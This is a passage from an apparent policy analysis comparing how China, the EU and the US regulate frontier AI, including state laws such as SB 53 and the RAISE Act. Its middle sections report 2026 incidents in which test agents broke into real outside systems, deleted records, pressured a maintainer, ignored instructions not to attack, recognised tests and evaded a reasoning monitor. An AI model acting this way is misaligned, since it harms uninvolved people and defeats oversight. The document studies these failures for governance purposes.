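A defender of narrow rules could therefore fairly reply that the CAC knows about regulation, whereas the institute knows about models. But this supports binding rules in general more than narrow ones, because the AI Act also creates filings, incident reports and enforcement cases. Narrow scope did give the CAC an earlier start. It was accepting generative AI filings in 2023, three years before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Most of its visible experience, however, concerns what models say rather than how they fail, so the early start is less of an advantage than it could have been.

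### From controlling content to preventing misuse

Some of the skills needed to control content also help prevent dangerous misuse. A tester checking whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent can begin with a bank of questions and a required refusal rate, much as a Chinese content examiner does. Filters, user records and procedures for withdrawing a service are useful in both cases.

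What regulators have learned about generative AI applies only partly to frontier risks. A trained official can recognise a banned slogan, but it takes a chemist to tell whether a synthesis route would work. An agent can also carry out an attack through a series of steps that each look harmless, so a filter that checks one answer at a time may miss it. Models can often recognise a test, so testers looking for loss of control may need to examine a model's internal workings or observe it over long tasks. Measuring how often the model refuses requests is little help with either.

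In the 2024 standard, Chinese regulators urged developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. But the standard's pass marks applied only to the 31 filing risks, which mostly concerned political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights, so developers had no test for the extreme risks.

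CAICT began to fill that gap on 10 February 2026, when it released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark. AI Safety in China reports that it added three areas to the existing tests of content, resistance to attack and applications:

- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
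- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them

The first results, for agents that run on a user's own device, are among the best evidence on whether safety in one area carries over to another. The agents rarely generated harmful content, but many still struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. These results are about the agents, not their regulators, but they suggest that a regulator who sees good scores on content could still be badly mistaken about how safe an agent is.

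Expanding a benchmark doesn't guarantee broader testing. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models, although its 2024 framework was broader. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of its new framework.

Observers at the same July 2026 conference in Shanghai disagree about how far official thinking has moved. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society, 2026), Alvin Graylin concludes that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and content. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Developers treat it as a compliance matter, and few pay attention to loss of control.

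Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, sees a major change since the previous year's conference. He points to a speech in which President Xi Jinping stressed the need to keep AI safe, and to a growing network of institutes that study frontier risks. The Shanghai laboratory presented a method for testing models and agents throughout their development, including how they use tools. Triolo takes this as a sign that Chinese researchers increasingly treat safety as an engineering problem.

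The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Graylin mostly describes regulators and companies, while Triolo mostly describes researchers and evaluators. Graylin also accepts that some safety institutions now take loss of control more seriously. Both accounts rely on a few days of conversations and presentations at an event where China wanted to make a good impression.

The evidence of a shift is therefore strong for testers and standards bodies and much weaker for the CAC. The new working group's priorities for 2026 include agents and safeguards, as well as emotional companions and data protection. The evidence for the CAC would be more persuasive if it had refused or delayed a model because of a dangerous capability, or required developers to include tests for such capabilities in their filings, but the public record so far shows neither.

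### Knowledge and authority in different hands

In both China and the United States, the bodies that know most about frontier models often can't give companies orders, and those with that authority often lack the skills to evaluate the models. Asia Society's roadmap calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

The Shanghai laboratory, the clearest Chinese case, trains large models, so its staff understand how developers build them and where tests can go wrong. But Triolo finds little public evidence that it has the legal authority to demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other companies, or that its results automatically affect approval. It also competes with some of the companies it might evaluate, which would be a serious conflict of interest if the state gave it that authority. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but its mandate centres on content and data.

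CAISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It doesn't license models or control their release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security.

Other parts of the American government have used broad powers to control access to frontier models. Asia Society describes an order under export control law that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because of concern about jailbreaks. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The government clearly had authority even without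 a comprehensive AI law, but outsiders can't tell how much technical evaluation went into these decisions.

The British institute's knowledge did little to protect its access to new models. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior official explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies".

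Access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that the administration had withdrawn its request, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed on 12 October that tests of the latest models were under way. The interruption probably did little damage. If access ended permanently, Britain could test models only after release, when attackers could use them too, and would lose the privileged access that lets testers study a model's safeguards closely.

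Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to compel companies to share models. Such a law might not have been enough, however, because another government with far more influence over Anthropic would have been asking the company not to share its model. Legal authority is most useful to a regulator when developers depend on access to its market.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining legal powers with technical capacity. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. But it is still building its testing capacity and has no published record of evaluations comparable to the British institute's. It can hire testers or share work with other institutes more easily than the British institute can acquire the power to fine. However, the AI Act gives it no general right to hold back a model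 until its tests are finished, so developers still largely decide when to release their models.

Combining technical knowledge and enforcement authority in one organisation could also make developers less candid. A developer may show a voluntary tester an embarrassing failure because the tester can't punish it. If the same official could impose a fine, the company's lawyers would want to read every message first. Britain's institute could face this problem if it gained enforcement powers, which supports the proposal in *From Turing to Tomorrow* for a separate regulator. That regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to understand the institute's findings and notice gaps in its testing.

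### What outsiders cannot know

Each government withholds a different part of the evidence. China keeps developers' self-assessments secret, and AI Safety in China notes that CAICT has historically removed companies' names from its test results. Without the names, a buyer can't tell which agent fails to refuse malicious tasks, and a researcher can't check whether a company improves from one round of testing to the next.

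The US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered" because of their cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The secrecy is sensible because a public threshold could reveal the government's own cyber capabilities. But if a model falls just below the threshold, nobody outside the process can judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

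Britain publishes more, though it also shares findings privately with developers and national security agencies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the results help companies make deployment decisions. The public can see that the institute finds problems, but can't tell how much difference it makes without a count of how often companies delayed or substantially changed a model because of a British test, and how often they released it anyway.

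Secrecy also biases any comparison of expertise. Britain may look better informed than China partly because it publishes more of what it knows. CNCERT or China's security ministries could have tested models for cyberattacks without telling anyone, as American agencies do. The public evidence shows much more about what the CAC asks of companies than about what the Chinese state knows.

Governments could disclose more without helping attackers. They could describe a jailbreak once the developer had fixed it, publish the number of models that failed a review, and give the date each company repaired a serious flaw. They could handle incident reports the same way. The Cabinet Office announced in October that Britain is considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. If ministers made this reporting a duty, officials would have a kind of record that three years of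 voluntary testing could not provide.

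## How each approach responds to a risk nobody had listed

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked real computer systems belonging to outsiders. No regulator had written a rule for this. The disclosures reached China, the EU and the US at the same time, so the case shows how three regimes respond to the same surprise.

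### What happened in the tests

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, and it later found a fourth. The agents in these incidents were doing cybersecurity exercises, in which a model typically has to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. Anthropic says that in all four of its incidents, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

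Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access on purpose and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

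AISI and Anthropic both published longer investigations on 23 October, concentrating on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested whether the model had attacked because it thought its target was simulated. They took a summary of the model's work just before the attack, added facts showing that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. When they asked it directly about the target, about four added facts were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued to attack in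 every run they observed, even with 16 facts added. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

That last figure is imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. The gap between the model's answers and its behavior is harder to dismiss, and six of the seven models in the experiment showed it.

Milder cases also occurred outside formal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and briefed the White House.

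### Dates of the official responses

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 28 July | AISI detects its incident and stops the tests within about an hour |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| Summer | The US Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI |
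| 2 August | The EU's AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September | A Chinese standards committee publishes Framework 3.0 |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House |
| 14 October | News breaks that the AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal EU investigations could open that month |
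| 31 December | Deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors under the accord |

### China's yearly framework

National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) was one of the first official texts to describe the behaviour. The committee, which sets China's cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework describes models that exploited flaws in an isolated test environment to escape it and break into real systems. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may start a cyberattack without being told to. The committee added a nine-page appendix on managing agent risks.

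The committee attributes the cases to industry reports, so Chinese officials seem to have learned of the problem largely from what foreign companies and testers published, rather than from Chinese developers' filings.

Version 1.0, from September 2024, treated loss of control as a future possibility, in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power. In version 2.0, a year later, the committee made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and added a method for grading risks. Version 3.0, two years after the first, cited reported cases, and it included the particular behaviour within about two months of Anthropic's first disclosure.

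None of this binds companies, though parts of it could become binding quite easily. About six months after the generative AI rule took effect, the same committee wrote the February 2024 standard that sets the tests for chatbot filings. The CAC could ask for tests of agents in the same way, but only from developers who have to file.

China's quickest response was also broad. The framework covers topics from biased training data to factory robots, and is in some respects wider than the AI Act. The committee could move fast because it revises the text every year, and because companies and ministries have little reason to fight over the wording of a document without legal force.

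### Whether the EU's law covers testing

The EU AI Act's binding rules on systemic risk had applied since August 2025, so they were already in force when the incidents happened. As signatories of the Code of Practice, OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days of learning of it.

The AI Office first relied on documents the two companies had volunteered. It found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Stanciuc adds that the Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. As of early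 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and the formal investigations could slip to January.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. The companies can cite Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in the kind of evaluation it runs before release, so on a plain reading the exemption fits them well.

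The Commission has two possible answers. The first is that Article 2 does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and these agents reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at Anthropic intended its agents to be online. The second answer is stronger. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the mention of development would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to this second argument.

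The Commission's case is probably strongest against a company that already sells models in this class and had reason to foresee the danger. It is weaker for a research model that the company never planned to release, and one of Anthropic's four incidents involved such a model. The companies could also argue about timing, because the main incidents happened after the duties began but before the Commission could enforce them. If a company appeals a fine, only the EU's courts can settle these points, and that could take years.

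Because the law was broad, officials had something to enforce, but nobody could tell in advance whether it covered a failed laboratory exercise. A company planning its tests in early 2026 could reasonably have concluded that the Act did not apply to those tests.

### Consumer law and a voluntary accord in the US

The US government once had a reporting duty that might have caught these incidents earlier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed evasion of human control among the dangers of advanced models, and it required developers to report safety test results to the government, including results for models still in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because neither step requires Congress to act.

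That left older law, including the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that Congress wrote in 1938 and the Federal Trade Commission enforces. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

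This law is even broader than the AI Act, and officials could use it without waiting for anyone to define an agent. But it was made to protect consumers, and many of the victims here were organisations that had never bought anything from the developer. To show deception, the agency would have to find a misleading statement, perhaps a company's claim about how carefully it tests. A company that promises a lot about safety would therefore be at more risk than one that promises nothing. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, although it can negotiate an order that binds the company for many years.

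Laws against hacking would be hard to apply for a different reason. The main US statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. When an AI agent breaks into a company that its developer has never heard of, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who intended it.

Meanwhile, the White House negotiated with companies, which signed the accord in September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors with inside access could examine a company's tests and its internal use of its models, which many laws cover poorly. The commitments are not legally binding, but the administration has other ways to pressure a company that backs out.

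### Recognition, duty and information compared

| | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| General danger named in an official text | September 2024 | June 2024, in a recital to the AI Act | October 2023, in an order since revoked |
| First known official response to the incidents | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Information requests, public by 14 October | Consumer protection inquiry, from summer 2026 |
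| Binding duty | None specific to agents under test | Since August 2025, scope disputed | General ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| Power to compel information | Clear for public services, less so for laboratory tests | Since 2 August 2026 | Subpoenas |
| Penalty by early December | None announced | None announced | None announced |

All three governments had named the danger in general terms by late 2024, each in a text describing an AI that evades or seizes control. Early recognition therefore doesn't distinguish their approaches, and it achieved little because nobody turned the descriptions into a rule on what an agent may do during a test.

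The EU leads on binding duties, provided its reading of the Act is upheld. To get information, the EU and the US both used powers that broad laws had given them before the incidents. China's regulators may have asked Chinese developers similar questions without announcing it, so the absence of public requests is weak evidence that they did not.

Regulatory lag lasts until enforcement, and no jurisdiction has reached that point. By early December, more than four months had passed since Anthropic's first disclosure, long enough for models' time horizons to more than double at METR's current estimate of the doubling time.

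Government powers played almost no part in discovering the incidents. Companies disclosed their own, and AISI found the others because it was running the test. If investigations end in large fines for companies that disclosed, others may search their records less thoroughly, unless the law also penalizes failure to disclose.

### Rules that begin at public release

China's generative AI rule exempts services that aren't open to the public, so a developer can run an agent internally for months, with access to email, code and the internet, before having to file anything. China's rule on AI companions wouldn't cover an agent that attacks a network, because that rule applies to services that form emotional relationships with users.

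This matters more because developers use their best models before releasing them, so dangerous behaviour can appear before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed an earlier model for 24 hours before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A day was too short to reproduce the long, networked tasks that concerned the company most. AISI likewise concluded that harm may come from agents working in internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models.

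A narrow law can cover internal use if its drafters think of it. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that requirement does not cover near misses such as these incidents, which injured nobody.

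Rules can also bind the wrong organisation. An outside partner built all the exercises in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred, and a foreign government body ran the AISI test. A duty that applied only to developers would leave both testers free to repeat the mistake, unless the developer controlled access by contract. Anthropic has since required partners to meet certain conditions before testing its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

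### When learning from mistakes comes too late

Lindblom's case for small steps assumes that officials can see a mistake, survive it and correct it. Critics of incremental rules for frontier AI doubt all three. After AISI's disclosure, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a related warning about safeguards, saying that detecting an incident after the fact will not be enough (Infosecurity Magazine, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026).

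The incidents support the doubt about visibility quite strongly. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the January break-in because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access too. In August, staff came across the break-in while collecting records for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A developer with less money or less interest might have stopped after the first search, and no regulator could have known that the search had missed something.

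Better models may make this harder. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. Anthropic found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it recognised simulations too often for the results to be informative. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test. A drop in bad results could therefore mean that models are safer or that they are more suspicious of tests.

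The harm stayed limited partly through luck. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Not all such harm is reversible. A company can replace stolen passwords and may be able to restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't recall copied user data.

A simple calculation shows how the delays add up. Suppose a warning sign appears today, officials or developers take D months to notice it, and a rule takes another L months. If a disaster of the same kind has a chance q of happening in any month, then

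chance of a disaster before the rule applies = 1 − (1 − q)^(D + L)

If a risk has a 1% chance of causing harm each month, takes seven months to notice (as with the January incident) and takes another seven months to make a rule for (as with China's companion rule), the chance of harm before the rule is made is about 13%. Cutting the rulemaking from seven months to two lowers that to just under 9%. Cutting the time to notice from seven months to one instead lowers it to just under 8%. The 1% is invented, but the comparison holds for any small and steady risk. For harms that nobody notices at first, governments may gain more from compulsory monitoring and reporting than from faster drafting.

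A 13% chance of disaster may be tolerable if the disaster is a fraud that costs a few thousand people some money. Accepting the same chance of a man-made epidemic would be reckless, and no later revision of the rule would make up for the harm.

### What a rule written in advance would have missed

Those who prefer to learn by doing can reply that a rule written without experience may guard against the wrong danger, and the incidents support them too. Version 1.0 of the Chinese framework described the risk of a self-aware AI that competes with people for control. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide the evidence. The models broke into other people's systems because they were trying too hard to finish an exercise. A test for self-awareness or ambition would probably not have flagged them.

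Even the developer misread the problem at first. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the model believed it was attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless, and that their reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Regulators writing a rule in August would have had good reason to require properly isolated test networks, but little reason to require tests of how a model handles evidence that its targets are real. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included an exercise with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

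The cases also had different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes between OpenAI, whose agents found a way out of containment; Anthropic and Meta, which accidentally connected their tests to the internet; and AISI, which did so deliberately. A rule on configuration would have helped Anthropic and Meta but not AISI. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

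If he is right, the reply is weaker against some broad duties than against others. A regulator doesn't need to know why agents misbehave to require that someone watches them during a test, that someone can stop them, and that the developer reports any contact with outside systems. A regulator could have written those duties in 2024. The reply is much stronger against detailed requirements that assume a particular cause, such as a fixed list of questions for the model or a specified network design.

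| Risk | Noticed early? | Reversible? | Which argument fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI images | Usually | Mostly | Learn and revise |
| Dependence on AI companions | Slowly | Partly | Learn and revise, with early limits for children |
| Agents that exceed their task | Only with monitoring | Mostly, so far | Learn and revise, once monitoring and reporting are compulsory |
| Help with biological weapons | Perhaps not before an attack | No | Act in advance |
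| A model beyond its developer's control | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Act in advance, without assuming a cause |

The 2026 incidents fall in the middle of the table. They were serious enough to expose a weakness but small enough to survive, so they are the kind of early error that Lindblom's method depends on. They came to light because a few organisations looked for them and published what they found, though little outside the EU's disputed duties required them to do so.

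Biological weapons are the clearest case for acting first. Specialists already know which kinds of help would be dangerous, so there is less reason to worry about guarding against the wrong thing, and a single failure could kill a great many people.

Loss of control is harder, because both arguments apply to it. The worst outcome might be permanent, yet the behaviour seen so far looked different from what officials had imagined. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulated tests. In one test, its newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so a regulator may learn little from the lower figure about what they would do on a real network.

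## How a broad law can be combined with narrow, revisable rules

A legislature can pass a broad statute that states aims and grants powers, and a regulator can write narrow rules under it and revise them as evidence comes in. China and the EU already do some of this, but neither has a procedure for AI rules that expire unless someone confirms them. China's measures on generative AI, for example, are called "interim" but have no end date.

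### Six parts and how they fail

| Part | What starts it | Who decides | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with aims and powers | Often a crisis | Legislature | Limits within which a regulator may write rules | Courts read the powers narrowly |
| Narrow rule | A risk the statute covers | Regulator | A specific duty | It assumes the wrong cause of harm |
| Compulsory information | An incident, a new model or a set date | Legislature or regulator | Incident reports and test results | Definitions leave out near misses, or nobody reads the reports |
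| Review trigger | A set date or a measured change in capability | Regulator or adviser | A revised rule or a recommendation | Legislators ignore the recommendation |
| Expiry date | The calendar | Whoever may renew the rule | Renewal, change or lapse | Legislators renew by habit or let the rule lapse by neglect |
| Emergency power | Evidence of urgent danger | Regulator or minister | A temporary duty | Officials overuse it, or a court blocks it |

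LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that agencies can usually update a definition faster than legislators can, because a bill can fail at more points. In the United States, however, a statute that leaves such updates to an agency has become harder to write. Federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (Garcia, 2026) argues that the ruling significantly weakened agencies' power to keep definitions current. If Congress wants an agency to redefine "frontier model" every year, it should therefore say so explicitly in the statute.

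American workplace law lets the Labor Department issue a temporary emergency standard without first taking comments if workers face "grave danger". The department then has six months to issue a permanent one. In November 2021 it used this power to make large employers require Covid-19 vaccination or weekly tests. The Supreme Court blocked the standard two months later because it thought Congress had probably given the department power over dangers at work, not over public health in general. A statute that simply told a regulator to make AI safe would invite the same kind of challenge.

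Drug law has the closest equivalent to a temporary rule on a new AI capability, since chemists can alter a banned molecule faster than legislators can ban the new version. The US Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a substance for two years after giving 30 days' notice, and can extend the ban by one year while it works on a permanent decision. British ministers have a similar power, limited to 12 months. In April 2012 they temporarily banned methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine. Their scientific advisers reviewed the evidence that autumn, and a permanent ban followed in February 2013.

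### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are narrow laws that regulate developers of frontier models. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and count later rounds of training toward the total.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
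| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes it occurred |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty in a case brought by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Built-in review | Yearly advice on three definitions, from 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended changes to the law, from 2028 |
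| Regulator's power to add duties | Almost none | Extra reporting and publication duties |

The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, when it uses outside evaluators and how it controls risks from using a model internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. New York imposes nearly identical duties, though California also protects employees who report dangers.

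Neither law sets a standard for how safe a model must be. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### How the power to update definitions shrank

California's legislators first proposed a much stronger review than the one they enacted. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by binding regulation. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update a definition. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature.

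The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), lists this change among several that legislators made to address opposition. They also dropped independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This last change is partly why the law would not cover most near misses like those of summer 2026. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

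The weaker review will make the law slower to adapt. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If legislators accept them and pass an ordinary bill that year, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. An agency with the power to change the number itself could do so in a few months.

New York's law also became weaker before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the governor's proposal a complete rewrite, which legislators then strengthened somewhat. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out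 third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

New York kept the rulemaking power that California gave up. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting duties. The office could probably require reports of near misses without new legislation. Its power to require safety measures is less clear. Hochul has said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But the rulemaking clause specifically mentions extra reporting and publication, so a developer would have a good argument that requiring a kill switch would take a new law.

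There is little public evidence yet of what either law has achieved. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and is due to publish its first anonymised summary in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. The New York office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and that the attorney general's new enforcement unit was still hiring a week later. Large developers have to pay for the office, so its budget should be fairly secure, but it may not be able to recruit people who understand the reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them with other states through an existing platform for financial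 regulators, which would at least make them available to more readers.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law could still override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court or attach conditions to federal money. Only Congress can replace state laws with a national one, and two draft bills in 2026 would have done so.

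The first came from a House Republican and a House Democrat in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft included audits of leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also override state laws.

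California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Even where federal law does not override it, the state can recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. New York copied this provision, and in mid-November it was still preparing for its law to take effect on 1 January.

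A federal override of state laws wouldn't necessarily reduce protection. Neither California nor New York can block a model because it is unsafe, and the Senate draft would create that power. New York also took most of its wording from California, so there is little to compare between the two laws beyond the reporting deadlines and New York's rulemaking power. This weakens the usual argument for leaving states free, which is that they can try different rules and compare the results. A three-year freeze on state laws would still be risky if the federal rules couldn't be changed quickly.

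### From principles to detailed rules, and perhaps to approval

*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, proposes that legislators first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as making their systems safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how each company applied these principles and urgently build their own expertise. As they learned which practices worked, they would probably turn more of the principles into specific rules, such as requiring a particular test before release.

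Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues prefer to start with principles because they assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that safety methods are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those methods. *From Turing to Tomorrow* similarly proposes a flexible, principles-based British regulator, but it isn't independent support because Markus Anderljung co-wrote both papers.

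SB 53 follows only part of this plan. Developers write their own frameworks, but no state agency has to judge whether a framework is good enough. If principles come without close supervision, the regulator may never learn enough to write better rules.

Approval regulation is at the other end of the scale. A company has to test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may be sold. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system for medicines would suit frontier AI. They found that it works for medicines partly because a drug is a stable, identifiable molecule, officials can see that trials are taking place, and doctors know many of the likely harms. Liver damage, for instance, has established measurements and decades of data.

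A frontier model fits these conditions poorly. Its developer or a customer can change its behaviour with further training or new software, so it is hard to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. For example, regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model can also cause harm before release, and approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent that.

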